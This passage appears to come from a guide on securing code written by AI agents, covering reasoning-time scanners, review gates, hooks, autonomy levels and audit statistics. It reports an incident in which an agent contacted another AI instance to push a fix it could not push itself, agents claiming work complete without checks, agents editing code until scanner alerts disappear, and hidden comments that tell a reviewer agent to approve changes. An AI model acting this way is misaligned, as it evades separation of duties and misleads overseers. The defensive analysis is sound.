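Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and they often draft the code there. In *SecReason*, Han, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that, in six open models, between 52% and nearly 100% of the delivered lines of code had already appeared word for word in the reasoning. Their system checks each completed statement in these drafts for flaws that a single statement can contain, such as an outdated encryption method. When the model finishes a function or block of code, the system also traces data across everything written so far.

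After an alert, SecReason adds a warning to the reasoning and lets the model continue. The warning includes the flawed code and a suggested fix. SecReason doesn't delete anything. In tests, a version that rolled back the draft did no better on one model and worse on the other.

SecReason's repairs were tested on two models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, using only tasks on which the model had written insecure code at least once. The share of runs that produced working, secure code was below 15% without SecReason and between 72.8% and 98.1% with it, depending on the model and benchmark.

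Those figures assume almost perfect rules, because an AI agent wrote the rules from the two models' own answers to the same tasks. When the researchers wrote rules from half the tasks and tested them on the other half, the rules detected only 7% of the insecure programs, compared with 97% on the half they came from. With Semgrep's standard rules, the share of working, secure code rose from 12.6% to 27.7% for Qwen and from 6.9% to 23.2% for Gemma. These gains are still substantial, and they better indicate what a team could expect from rules not fitted to the flaws in its own code.

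The most useful comparison for timing is between SecReason and a repair loop with the same rules and warnings. The only important difference was that the loop waited until the model had finished. The earlier warnings raised the share of working, secure code by 2 to 6 percentage points, which was statistically significant for Qwen but not for Gemma. The loop used 1.5 to 2.4 times as many tokens as SecReason. These results and the small gap between Steering and FDSP suggest that earlier warnings mainly reduce the number of tokens needed for repair, and that the quality of the rules matters much more than when they run.

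The content of the warning matters too. When the warning left out the suggested fix, SecReason's share of working, secure code fell by 20 points on Qwen and 26 on Gemma. The lack of a suggested fix may also explain why Comment, which passes on only Semgrep's message, did so much worse than Steering on DeepSeek.

False alerts caused fewer additional failures with SecReason than with the repair loop. Han and colleagues took 15 tasks that the models had solved securely and altered the rules to flag harmless code. Failures rose by at most 4 points with SecReason, compared with 5 to 11 points with the repair loop. In a sample of these runs, the model explicitly rejected SecReason's warning 45% of the time, whereas it accepted the loop's warning 75% of the time. Models may question a warning more readily when it appears during their reasoning than when it comes as a new request to "fix it". However,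 the BaxBench experiment used different models and false alerts, so the way the warning is delivered may not fully explain the contrast with the 79 of 83 cases.

Scanning the reasoning added at most 3.2% to generation time. The main obstacle is that the system needs the raw reasoning, which OpenAI and Google do not provide to customers. A team running an open model on its own servers could use the system, but a team using Codex would have to wait for OpenAI to build something similar.

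### Why a clean scan proves little

An analyzer that guides a repair is a poor measure of the result. On RiskyPy, four methods (FDSP with either of two analyzers, Comment, and Steering) significantly increased the share of working programs without alerts on all three models. The separate security judge found a significant gain in only 2 of these 12 comparisons, Steering and the standard version of FDSP, both on DeepSeek. For Steering on DeepSeek, the improvement was 47 points according to the analyzers and 12 according to the judge.

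*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a systematic review of 628 studies, cites a re-evaluation in which static analyzers overestimated the security of generated code by 7 to 21 times. Code that does nothing is easy to make secure, and between 37% and 60% of the outputs that counted as secure didn't work.

Kadam also ran an analyzer loop on four models, including Claude Opus 5.5. In each round, the model received up to three alerts, and the loop kept a revision only if the public tests still passed and the number of alerts fell. The table gives the results for Opus, along with those for a simpler alternative that asks for four solutions and keeps the best, judged by the public tests and the analyzers.

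| Method | Solutions with a security alert | Working and secure, according to tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 42.7% | 74.9% |
| Best of four attempts | 31.2% | 78.2% |
| Analyzer loop | 13.8% | 79.9% |

The loop removed two thirds of the alerts, but its 5-point gain on the security tests was within the margin of error. This contrast is clear even though the two columns come from different sets of tasks. On tests and attacks, the loop never beat the best of four attempts by more than that margin with any of the four models. Kadam then compared published security techniques with best-of-several sampling on another model. Of 29 techniques, 23 reduced a detector's hits more than sampling did, but only 6 produced a larger share of working, secure code.

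On BaxBench, the loop raised the share of working, secure applications by 5 and 6 percentage points on two Gemma models, compared with a single attempt. FDSP had left only 2.4% of DeepSeek's BaxBench applications working. One likely reason for the difference is that the loop required the tests to keep passing, although the models and the analyzers' settings also differed. A hand-over loop should therefore run the tests after every repair, including at least one test against the software as the company will deploy it.

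Even an analyzer that plays no part in the repair makes many mistakes. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, had reviewers inspect 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o, each for one weakness. The reviewers judged 61% of the programs secure. Semgrep was right about only 65% of the individual programs, but it rated a similar share secure, 60%, because its missed flaws and false alarms nearly cancelled out.

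| Analyzer | Share of real flaws it flagged | Share of its alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 54% | 52% |
| CodeQL | 34% | 67% |
| Only where both agreed | 30% | 76% |

We can use CodeQL's 34% to roughly estimate how much a hand-over scan could help the invoice company. In its busy week, 8.8 vulnerabilities escape. If the scan caught 34% of all flaws and the agent repaired every one, about 5.8 would escape. With the analyzers' 5.6% from SecEvalPlus, about 8.3 would escape. Neither reduction applies if CodeQL already blocks merges.

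A second analyzer provides a better check only if its rules differ from the first's. Semgrep and Bandit share rules for several common flaws, and their alerts rose and fell together in the RiskyPy results. Attacks on the running code are a more independent check, and for the upload feature, the tests derived from the written requirement can serve as those attacks.

### Commits that a local hook never sees

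Besides the harness's hooks, many teams use Git hooks, programs that Git runs on a developer's machine when someone makes a commit. A common one searches each commit for passwords. Galstian (2026) explains in *Secure SDLC When Agents Write the Code* that this protection depends on where the commit is made. An agent in the cloud can ask the hosting service to create a commit on the service's own servers, in which case the hook on the developer's machine never runs. Galstian, who writes for the agent vendor Augment Code, imagines a team that arrives on Monday to find 40 pull requests from one agent, none of which has been through the password check.

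Local hooks have other gaps. Git does not copy them when a developer clones a repository, so a new colleague may not have them, and any developer can bypass them. A hook in one harness does not run for an agent in another. GitHub may mark a commit made on its servers as "Verified", but the label concerns where the commit came from and does not show that the code passed a scan.

Teams should use local hooks for fast feedback and repeat the important checks on the server, because every change to the main codebase passes through it. Push protection can reject a push that contains a password, and a required CI check can block a merge if it fails. To find gaps, the team can list every way an agent can create a commit, then test each one with a fake password.

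### A setup order

A team that switches on every rule at once will send its agent hundreds of alerts of unknown quality. This order starts with the checks that are hardest to regret:

1. **Block secrets and check packages.** Turn on push protection on the server and add a hook that checks a package before the agent installs it. The repairs are usually small, and a leaked key or a malicious package can do harm before anybody reviews the code.
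2. **Turn on the hand-over scan.** Run the tests again after each repair.
3. **Try further rules silently.** Galstian suggests running a new gate for two to four weeks without letting it block anything. During that time, a person should label a sample of alerts as right or wrong.
4. **Remove rules that contradict the software's design.** The rule about network addresses is an example for any service that runs in a container.
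5. **Send the agent alerts that need only a small fix.** Good candidates are an unsafe XML parser, an outdated hash function and a switched-off certificate check. Include a recommended fix, and let the agent reject an alert if it can point to the requirement that makes the flagged code necessary. Use a file hook for these rules if tasks are long or nobody watches the session.
6. **Let further rules block merges last.** Galstian reports that MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, required an automated review check to be right 95% of the time before it could do so.

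Fixing violations of some rules, such as those about `eval` and shell commands, requires restructuring the code. Until the team has seen its own model make these fixes without breaking anything, it should check these rules at hand-over, when the tests can run on complete code. Rules about who may open a file should go into the written requirements and tests from the start, rather than relying on a scanner to catch violations.

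For each alert, the log should record:

- the rule, the scanner's version and the line of code;
- which mechanism raised the alert and the exact text the agent received;
- what the agent did, such as repairing the code, rejecting the alert, deleting the feature or adding a comment that tells the scanner to ignore the line;
- the test results before and after;
- the extra time and tokens;
- whether the same alert came back in CI.

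The log should also list the sessions in which the agent never called an available scan, because otherwise a session with no scan looks the same as one whose scan found no problems.

Suppose the invoice company tries three rules for a month on copies of its agents' changes. The results are invented.

| Rule | Alerts sent | Real flaws | Alerts that disappeared | Changes that then failed a test | Decision |
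|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe XML parser | 24 | 20 | 22 | 0 | Send after every edit |
| Command passed to the shell as text | 18 | 11 | 12 | 4 | Keep for hand-over |
| Server listens on all addresses | 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 | Switch off |

If the company had logged only the alerts that disappeared, the rule about network addresses would have had a perfect score.

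## Reviewing independently before merge

When a scanner runs in the agent's session, the agent sees the alerts and can keep changing the code until they disappear, even if the flaw remains. A person or another agent who reviews the change after hand-over starts without the writing agent's reasoning. This reviewer can compare the finished change with the current main codebase, and the writing agent cannot edit the reviewer's verdict.

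Reviewing code in a new session matters even when the same model writes and reviews it. The original session's context still holds the intermediate reasoning and trade-offs behind the code. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) found that one review in a new session did better than two in the original session, where the second review gave no clear gain over the first. The language of the reviews also differed, which may explain part of the result. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models that reviewed their own provably vulnerable programs recognized the problem in 70 of 89.

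A model from another developer may do better still, either because it makes different mistakes or because it is stronger. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) had three outside models review work by Claude Opus 4.6, but acknowledges that its design cannot separate the two explanations.

Context helps an agent repair a flaw, but a reviewer needs to know what the code is for, not why its author thought it was right. A sensible compromise is to give the reviewer the request and the written security requirements, but not the coding session.

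The team also has to set up the review so that the verdict is independent. The reviewing agent should load its instructions from the main branch, because the writing agent can edit the files on the branch under review. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that agents supersede human inspection, concedes that an attacker could hide text in a comment or a variable name telling the reviewing agent to approve the change. A comment written in good faith can also mislead the reviewer. If the writing agent notes that "the storage service checks ownership", the reviewer should confirm this in the storage service's code.

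### A check that neither service makes

Suppose the invoice company keeps customers' files in a storage service, which its web service calls to fetch them. The code for both is in one repository. On Monday, an agent starts building a new download page in the web service. It reads the storage service's code, which returns a file only to its owner, so it leaves the ownership check out of the page. On Tuesday, another agent proposes removing the check from the storage service, because every existing page already makes it and the duplicate slows down each request. A developer confirms this and merges the change. On Wednesday, the first agent hands over its page, and neither the page nor the storage service now checks who owns a file.

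Both agents were right about the code they could see. Even a perfect scanner would find nothing wrong in the first agent's branch, which still contains Monday's storage service, because the flaw exists only when the page is combined with the current main codebase. The pull request's changed lines don't show the flaw either, because they don't include the storage service. A reviewer has to follow a request from the page into the storage service and see which of them checks the owner. The ownership test from the written requirements can also catch the flaw if it runs both services.

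*From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) describes a similar flaw in a real project. A pull request accepted an identifier from the user, and unchanged code elsewhere used it to look up saved data without checking that the data belonged to the user's project. An AI reviewer blocked the pull request, but for an unrelated problem with how the page displayed secrets, and fixing that problem would have left the flaw in place.

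To measure how often this happens, the researchers compared CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial reviewer, with their own system, PRGuard, on 31 pull requests with known flaws. In 14 of them, the flaw was a missing safeguard, such as an ownership check.

| Result | CodeRabbit | PRGuard, running on a DeepSeek model |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked, of all 31 | 24 | 22 |
| Named the actual flaw, of all 31 | 16 | 22 |
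| Blocked, of the 14 with a missing safeguard | 9 | 9 |
| Named the actual flaw, of those 14 | 3 | 9 |

CodeRabbit named 16 of the 24 flaws whose evidence was in files the pull request touched, and none of the seven whose evidence was elsewhere. CodeQL's extended security rules applied to 21 of the cases and found none of the flaws.

Before any model reasons about the change, a fixed program in PRGuard collects the code that calls the changed functions, the code they call, and similar code that includes the expected check. A model then proposes flaws, and a separate model call tests each proposal against the repository. The comparison with CodeRabbit probably makes PRGuard look better than it is, because another version of PRGuard had discovered 12 of the 31 flaws. Of the other 19, each system named 12. This bias doesn't affect CodeRabbit's own results, which show that a reviewer can block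 a flawed pull request for the wrong reason. That is particularly risky when an agent makes the repairs, because it will fix whatever the review describes and resubmit.

### How Anthropic reviews its own code

Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, describes a review process built around a shortage of human reviewers in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. Claude writes about 80% of the code Anthropic merges, and the company's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. These figures come from Anthropic, which sells Claude.

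Before any code exists, Claude reads a project's design document together with company policies and past decisions, and a team can approve its own project if Claude rates the risk as low. While an agent writes code, it gets rules for secure code from CLAUDE.md files and shared instructions. When an agent discovers a new type of bug, the team adds a rule to the relevant file. A plugin also has Claude review the code and conversation during the work and suggest improvements. Some customers use a hook to make this review compulsory, but Anthropic keeps it advisory and runs its mandatory check in CI.

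There, several reviewer agents examine each pull request, each with one narrow focus and access to records of past incidents. Static analyzers post their findings on the same pull request. Clinton prefers several narrow agents because a general reviewer spreads its effort too thinly, while narrow agents can catch each other's mistakes and "do not share biases and blindspots". The last claim is doubtful if the agents all run on Claude, given AWS's warning about reviews by the same model.

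Anthropic sorts its code into tiers by risk. Some entire codebases require human approval, while in others Claude can review and merge changes. The company logs every automatic approval and the reasons for it, and people review a sample weighted towards riskier changes. A further round of tests checks rules such as "user A can never read user B's data" and triggers extra manual reviews. The invoice company needs that rule about user data for its two services.

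A new reviewer agent starts in shadow mode, where a person must approve its comments until it has earned trust. The security team also tries to get malicious changes past it.

Clinton reports that the share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, and links this to a requirement that agents prove each finding is valid. The figure measures how often reviewers comment, not how many comments were right or how many flaws they missed. A more informative estimate is that the automatic checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, though these bugs were not necessarily security flaws.

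One incident at Anthropic shows how agents can get around a separation of duties. When an alert fires, an agent investigates the cause and sometimes writes a fix, but it can only read production logs, write documents and post in company channels. After a model upgrade, and without being told to, this agent used Slack to contact another Claude instance, which could write code, and asked it to push the fix. A human review gate stopped the change.

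Clinton concludes that a limit on an agent's access has to include its access to other agents. This also applies to review, because if the writing agent can message the reviewer, it can argue for its own change, and the review is no longer independent.

### How Figma made its reviewer accurate

The design-software company Figma focused on how many of a reviewer's findings are right, which Clinton's figures don't show. *Anthropic and Meta Agents be Hackin'*, an issue of the tl;dr sec newsletter, whose author works at OpenAI, summarizes Figma's account. Figma's agents review every pull request using a shared policy with 68 precedents about what counts as a threat.

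At first, only 15% of the reviewer's findings were real problems. The team labelled the false positives from eight weeks of pull requests by hand and raised this share, known as precision, to 80%. InfoQ's *How Figma Uses AI Agents for Security* (2026) reports that reaching 80% took less than a month. A second review step then raised recall, the share of real flaws that the reviewer finds, by roughly 30%.

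Figma's engineers advise others to work in the same order. In a passage quoted by InfoQ, they explain that a company can measure only recall with its old bugs. To measure precision, people have to look at new findings and decide which are wrong.

Figma tested recall on 66 real vulnerabilities that its human reviewers and static analyzers had missed, 46 from outside researchers through the bug-reporting platform HackerOne and 20 from incidents and audits. Claude Code and Codex, which Figma runs in parallel because they catch different bugs, together caught 50 of the 66 (75.8%). With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 64% to 85%. The rate could also be lower on new flaws if Figma had used lessons from these 66 when writing its precedents. Even half that rate would be valuable, since the existing checks had missed all of these flaws.

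### What happens to agents' security changes on GitHub

*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines how maintainers treat agents' security work. It covers 1,293 pull requests whose main purpose was security, for example to fix a vulnerability or add a login check, selected from the same 33,596 agent pull requests that Kraishan examined. The data end in the third quarter of 2025.

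| Pull requests | Merged, of those closed | Median time to close |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, security-related | 61.5% | 3.9 hours |
| Agents, other | 77.3% | 0.1 hours |
| People, security-related | 79.2% | 7.0 hours |
| People, other | 83.5% | 4.4 hours |

The gap in merge rates between security-related and other pull requests is 15.8 percentage points for agents and 4.3 for people. Much of the difference comes from which agents did each kind of work, though Siddiq and colleagues interpret it as extra caution towards agents' security changes. Codex produced few of the security-related pull requests but most of the others, and maintainers merged over 85% of its pull requests in each group. Weighting each agent's two merge rates by its number of security-related pull requests shrinks the gap to about 4 points, close to the gap for people.

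Maintainers merged security-related and other pull requests at about the same rate when the descriptions were short or medium-length. But among the third with the longest descriptions, they merged 53.4% of security-related pull requests, compared with 60.2% of the others.

Rejected pull requests tended to have longer titles and descriptions, while security terms in the title made little difference. These correlations don't show why maintainers rejected the work. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, looked for reasons in 600 rejected agent pull requests of all kinds. In 38%, no person had meaningfully engaged with the work. Another 23% duplicated other pull requests, 17% failed builds or tests, and 3% were technically wrong. None of the paper's 11 categories covers security flaws, so a high rejection rate is poor evidence that reviewers are catching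 vulnerabilities.

The study also covers only changes with a stated security purpose. The removal of the storage service's check was described as a speed improvement, so it would probably have counted as ordinary work. Half of agents' ordinary pull requests closed within about seven minutes, and many had no recorded review. Kraishan found review records for 51.2% of Copilot's pull requests but only 5.4% of Codex's.

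### Should an AI reviewer be a gate?

The case for AI reviewers depends on their catching flaws that people and fixed rules have missed. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 265 such flaws from nine large projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. They gave each AI reviewer the change that introduced a flaw, the commit message and the repository, with no hint that anything was wrong. A reviewer got credit only if it explained the flaw's actual cause.

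The best four models found between 74.0% and 78.1% of the flaws, and the weakest found 32.5%. As with SusVibes, we can't use these results to compare AI reviewers with people, because the cases were all changes that maintainers had merged. But AI reviewers can catch many flaws that people let through.

The results were worse for flaws like the invoice company's. Across the eight models, recall was about half for logic errors and nearly three quarters for memory errors. Recall fell from around 70% when the cause was in one file to under 40% when the cause was spread over five or more. In 68% of the misses, the reviewer commented on a file that contained the flaw but described a different problem. The projects use C, C++ and Rust, so the figures may not apply to web services.

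*LLM Security Automation Isn't a Drop-In Scanner Yet* argues against using AI review as the only gate. Its main objections are that reviews vary between runs, cost too much, take too long and include invented findings.

**Cost and delay** are the weakest objections to reviewing single changes. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5.5 took an average of 1.4 minutes and cost an estimated $0.44 per review, so reviewing 200 changes a week would cost $88. GLM 5.3 found about as many flaws but cost $4.99 per review, or nearly $1,000 a week. The objections are stronger for scans of a whole repository, which the article also covers.

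**Varying results.** Snyk's repeated reviews of the same code, described earlier, support this objection. The article suggests measuring the variation by reviewing each of three commits five times and comparing the findings. Better context seems to make findings more consistent. Synthesia's *Automating code security reviews with Claude* reports this improvement after the company added files describing the threats to each part of its code, but gives no figures.

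**False blocks.** Because most changes are clean, even a fairly accurate reviewer can block more clean changes than flawed ones. PRGuard, running on DeepSeek, blocked 49 of 63 flawed pull requests and 4 of 50 repaired ones. If 10 of the invoice company's 200 weekly changes had flaws, a reviewer with these rates would block about 8 flawed changes and 15 clean ones. The company might see fewer false blocks than this, because the repaired changes all involved sensitive code and ordinary changes give a reviewer less to object to.

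Requiring proof addresses much of this. The article proposes letting an AI finding block a merge only if it comes with evidence, such as a failing test, and Anthropic's reviewers have a similar rule. For the missing ownership check, the proof would be a test in which one customer downloads another's invoice. Once that test exists, the finding no longer varies between runs. Cloudflare uses one model to find flaws and another to validate them, which also removes false findings. But neither method catches a flaw that no reviewer noticed.

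This makes automatic approval much harder to justify than automatic blocking. A false block uses some of a developer's or an agent's time, while a false approval can release a flaw that nobody has looked for. *The End of Code Review* accepts that a model may silently approve code that a person would have questioned, and proposes requiring several agents on different models to agree. Yang and colleagues' results suggest how much this can help. If the top four models' mistakes were independent, all four would miss about one of the 265 flaws. In fact, all four missed the same 24, and adding the other four models caught only one of those.

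Specialized software around the model does not reliably improve recall. OpenAI's Codex Security plugin lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's recall by 8.3 points, mostly because it more often reported nothing. Anthropic's Defending Code harness raised Opus 5.5's recall by 7.7 points, but it cost about ten times as much and produced many more findings to read.

An AI reviewer can therefore reasonably block a merge at any autonomy level if it proves its findings. It should replace a human reader only for changes whose failure the company can tolerate. In the invoice company's busy week, nobody would review most changes without an AI reviewer.

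### Routing each change

Meta already routes changes by risk on a large scale. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe RADAR, a system that has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. It first considers where a change came from. If a fixed program makes the same edit throughout the codebase, people approve the program once. An AI-written change has to pass three checks of its own:

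- It must not touch excluded code, such as code covered by financial-reporting law.
- A model that predicts production incidents must give it a low enough risk score.
- An AI reviewer must find no sign of risk and be at least 8 out of 10 confident.

For agents that work from standing prompts, each prompt also needs a 60-day record without a production incident, and a daily cap limits how many of its changes can merge. Approved changes wait for a set time, during which a person can still reject them. Anything that fails a check goes to a human reviewer.

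Changes that go through RADAR are reverted a third as often as other changes and cause incidents a fiftieth as often. Adams and colleagues do not treat this as proof that RADAR caused the difference. The system accepts only changes that already looked safe, which would probably cause fewer incidents under any reviewer. Undiscovered vulnerabilities would not show up in either rate.

Routing adds a risk of its own. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that a dangerous change classified as low-risk skips the very review it needed, and suggests an extra stage to check the routing decisions. With that in mind, a smaller team could proceed as follows:

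1. **List the high-risk code first.** Include login, access control, payments, the CI setup and agents' instruction files. The last are easy to overlook because they look like documentation.
2. **Route by the code, not the description.** A program should check which files and functions a change touches. The agent that removed the storage service's ownership check described its work as a speed improvement.
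3. **Keep automatic approval narrow.** Limit it to changes that a fixed tool can confirm leave the program's behaviour alone, such as formatting. A change that deletes or weakens a test doesn't qualify.
4. **Look up the route** in the table below, which uses Feng and colleagues' levels. It is a proposal that combines the evidence above, and nobody has tested it.
5. **Send doubtful cases to a person.** These include disputed findings, disagreements between reviewers and changes too large to follow, which the agent should usually split. A review that crashes or times out counts as no review.
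6. **Sample what nobody read.** Each week, a person should read a few random changes from both the automatic and AI-reviewed routes, and check whether each took the right route.

| Level | Low risk | Ordinary | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2. Operator, collaborator | Automatic approval after CI | AI review, since the developer saw the code as it took shape | AI review and a second developer |
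| 3. Consultant | Automatic approval after CI | AI review, then the developer reads the change | AI review and a second developer |
| 4–5. Approver, observer | Automatic approval after CI, with a sample read | AI review by an agent that has passed a trial in shadow mode, with a sample read; until then, a person reads every change | AI review, a human reader with security knowledge, and tests that the writing agent cannot alter |

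The high-risk column requires a person at every level because these flaws cause harm that a team cannot undo. A company that follows OWASP's rule would also need a person in the other two columns.

In its busy week, the invoice company might classify 60 of its 200 changes as low-risk, 120 as ordinary and 20 as high-risk. If the AI reviewer has passed its trial, the company could use its 40 human reviews for all 20 high-risk changes, 12 ordinary changes with disputed findings, and a random sample of 8 from the rest. Tuesday's change to the storage service would be high-risk because it touches access control. Wednesday's download page would be too, provided the company's list covers every page that returns a customer's file, not only the code that already contains a check.

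## Raising or lowering the level on evidence

The invoice company's routing rules can go out of date. Its AI reviewer passed a trial with one version of a model, and its list of high-risk code describes the current service. If the model or the service changes, a level that suited an agent in March can be wrong by June. The company can allow for this by treating an autonomy level as a permission that it can withdraw. It would grant the permission for one class of task, such as edits to help pages, based on evidence from that class. Without such a grant, the level will depend largely on the developer, since Wu and colleagues found that autonomy varies far more between developers than between activities.

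### The Soei levels and their gates

In *Soei*, Khan and Kumar K S (2026) set out a detailed proposal of this kind for coding agents. They began with 45 sessions that one developer ran with the Copilot agent between April and October 2026, and divided them into episodes, each running from one human request to the next. In about 23% of the episodes that changed code (95% interval, 17% to 36%), the agent handed back control without any check after its last edit. Of the 322 to-do items the agent marked complete after editing files, 186 (58%) had no check between the edit and the marking. A person was there to catch these omissions, but nobody would be if the agent merged its own work. Khan and Kumar K S therefore propose a gate for each level, which is the evidence that must exist before the agent is given that level.

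| Level | What the agent may do | Human role | Evidence required first |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0. Suggest | Propose code | Applies every change | None |
| L1. Assisted edit | Edit files in a workspace | Approves the agent's steps | A log that separates edits that succeeded from edits the agent only requested; a report of unchecked work at each hand-back |
| L2. Verified edit | Edit and hand back without approval of each step | Reviews only work that has no check behind it or that a check contradicts | A check or a warning flag for every claim of completion; an unverified hand-back rate within the target; no leaked secrets |
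| L3. Multi-agent autonomy | Run sessions and sub-agents that build on each other's work | Samples the work for audit | A record of the exact file versions in every hand-off; claim precision on target; alerts about contradicted claims |
| L4. Unattended delivery | Merge and deploy within a policy | Sets the policy and reviews audits | A signed record of where each product came from; completion confirmed by independent tests; a log that can be replayed; automatic withdrawal if results get worse |

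The gates rely on five main measures:

- **Unverified hand-back rate** is the share of code-changing episodes that end with no check after the last edit. It was about 23% in the sessions studied.
- **Claim precision** is the share of items marked complete that have a check behind them. It was 42%, and the proposed target for L3 is at least 95%.
- **Verified completion rate** is the share of tasks that pass an independent test. The study had no such tests, so it has no figure.
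- **Lineage coverage** is the share of cases in which the log can trace work that one session took over from another. The prototype traced all 24 linked pairs of sessions, but by file name and not by exact version.
- **Secret leak rate** counts passwords and keys in stored or exported records. The raw logs had 1,326 records with strings that looked like credentials, and the prototype's own log had none.

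The team replays a standard set of tasks whenever something changes and monitors results in production. If a measure crosses its threshold, the agent automatically loses its autonomy level for that class of task. A new model that hands back more unchecked work would trigger a demotion even if its code looked better.

Nobody has tested the gates. The prototype only observes and cannot grant or withdraw a level, and the standard set of tasks does not exist yet. The prototype also records that a check ran but not whether it passed, so a failed test counts as proof. Only L1 is achievable now, according to Khan and Kumar K S's own roadmap.

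The gates also measure very little security. Apart from leaked secrets, they test whether the agent checked its work, and in these sessions only 4.5% of the checks were formal tests. Most often the agent ran what it had changed. In the upload feature, it could satisfy the L2 gate by uploading a file and seeing it arrive, while any customer could still read anyone's invoices. Since people at L2 review only unproved or contradicted work, nobody would read that code. A team that adopts the levels should add attacks to the standard tasks and have a person read high-risk changes at every level.

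The L3 record of exact versions would be more useful for security. In the storage-service example, it could have shown that Wednesday's download page relied on code that Tuesday's change had replaced.

### Other ways to grant a level

Osmani's simpler rule is that the level should depend on the verification available, not on the name of the task. A team can apply it by asking how quickly it would know that the agent was wrong, how cleanly it could undo the work, and what would prove the work right. If the agent's summary is the only answer to the last question, the team has no basis for a high level.

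Osmani also lists measures to track at each level. Many of them, such as the time between interventions, the longest successful unattended run and the number of actions per instruction, measure how independently the agent works. They show which level the agent is working at, but not whether that level is justified. The rework rate and the rate of escaped defects are better evidence for a promotion because they measure the quality of the result.

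*The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) adds an owner and an expiry date. The matrix is a table for security teams that use AI agents, with one row per workflow. Each row sets separate levels, from L0 (manual) to L4 (independent), for reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting. It also lists the accountable owner, the point at which somebody can approve or reverse an action, the remaining risk, and the events that reopen the decision. Only the owner can raise a level. If the expiry date passes without a renewal, everything above L2 drops to L2, where a person approves each action. This is deliberately inconvenient, to give the owner a reason to look at the evidence promptly.

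In one of Zeltser's invented rows, an agent may switch off firewall rules that nobody has used for 90 days, but an engineer must approve each permanent deletion. If the cleanup causes even one outage, switching rules off should require approval too. The agent can be allowed to delete rules without approval after two quarters without a problem.

The matrix needs some adjustment for code. Zeltser classes an action as a write if the agent can undo it with the authority it already has, so a merge would be a write. But reverting the merge doesn't recover invoices that strangers have already downloaded. Zeltser makes the same point about granting somebody a permission, and puts the lasting harm in the risk column. The matrix also limits actions that could do serious harm to L2 or below when the agent reads content from outsiders, who may hide instructions in it. For a coding agent, such content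 would include bug reports from strangers.

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body (a government institute, a non-profit or a company) issue autonomy certificates, digital documents that state the highest level at which an agent may operate. The agent's developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument, with evidence, that the agent operates at a certain level and no higher. The issuer would then run its own private tests. A change to the model, prompts, tools or environment would require a renewal, though a minor update might be processed faster.

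Feng and colleagues suggest finding the level through an assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a user gives approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on until the agent succeeds. The least user involvement that works determines the level. If success means only that the software runs, an agent that builds a working but insecure upload feature by itself would rate as Level 5. The certificate's issuer also can't know whether the invoice company's reviewers read the code. A buyer would learn from the certificate how often to expect questions from the agent, but would still have to decide which changes someone needs to read.

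| Design | What the level applies to | Who or what decides | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and Kumar K S | An agent on one class of task | Measures that meet a gate | A measure that crosses its threshold |
| Osmani | A task | The team, from the verification it has | No fixed rule |
| Zeltser | One kind of action in one workflow | A named person | A trigger event or an expiry date |
| Feng and colleagues | One version of an agent in one environment | An outside body | A change to the agent or its environment |

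A small company can start with Zeltser's format, since it requires no new software, and apply Osmani's rule when it fills in the rows. One grant at the invoice company might be:

> Agents' edits to help pages may merge after CI and an AI review, and a person reads ten of them each week. The web team's lead is responsible for this. This permission ends on 1 March, or sooner if the model changes or one of these edits exposes customer data.

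### What a clean record can show

Before renewing that grant, the lead will want to know whether any of the changes had a vulnerability. Suppose the team audits *n* randomly chosen changes after merge and finds nothing. If the true share of flawed changes is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n*

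The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the shortcut to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients. The exact formula is better for smaller samples.

The last column of this table uses the six-developer team, which merges about five changes a week to login and access control.

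| Audited changes, all clean | The flaw rate could still be as high as | Weeks to collect that many access-control changes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 6 |
| 100 | 3% | 20 |
| 300 | 1% | 60 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 600 |

Thirty clean changes are weaker evidence than they may seem, because an agent that puts a flaw in 5% of its changes has a 21% chance of making thirty without one. If the company tried five such agents, there would be a 70% chance that at least one had a clean record, and that agent would probably look like the best choice.

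To show that fewer than 1% of changes contain a flaw, a team needs to audit about 300 changes and find no flaws, which takes 300 hours at an hour per audit. If it finds one flaw, it can still show this with about 475 audits in total. The team should choose its sample size in advance, because auditing until the results look good makes the bound unreliable.

The bound also assumes that the auditors find every flaw. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a "zero events" result to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, at how many patients and for how long. If tests with planted flaws show that the auditors catch 80%, the flaw rate after 300 clean changes could still be as high as 1.25%.

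A clean record is almost useless for ruling out rare, severe flaws. Suppose the company could accept at most one access-control change in 1,000 that exposes customers' invoices. The six-developer team would need over 11 years to collect enough evidence, and its model would change many times before then. The company should therefore keep a human reader and an ownership test on these changes even if the record is clean. It can also reduce the harm from a flaw that gets through, such as by limiting how many invoices one account can download in an hour.

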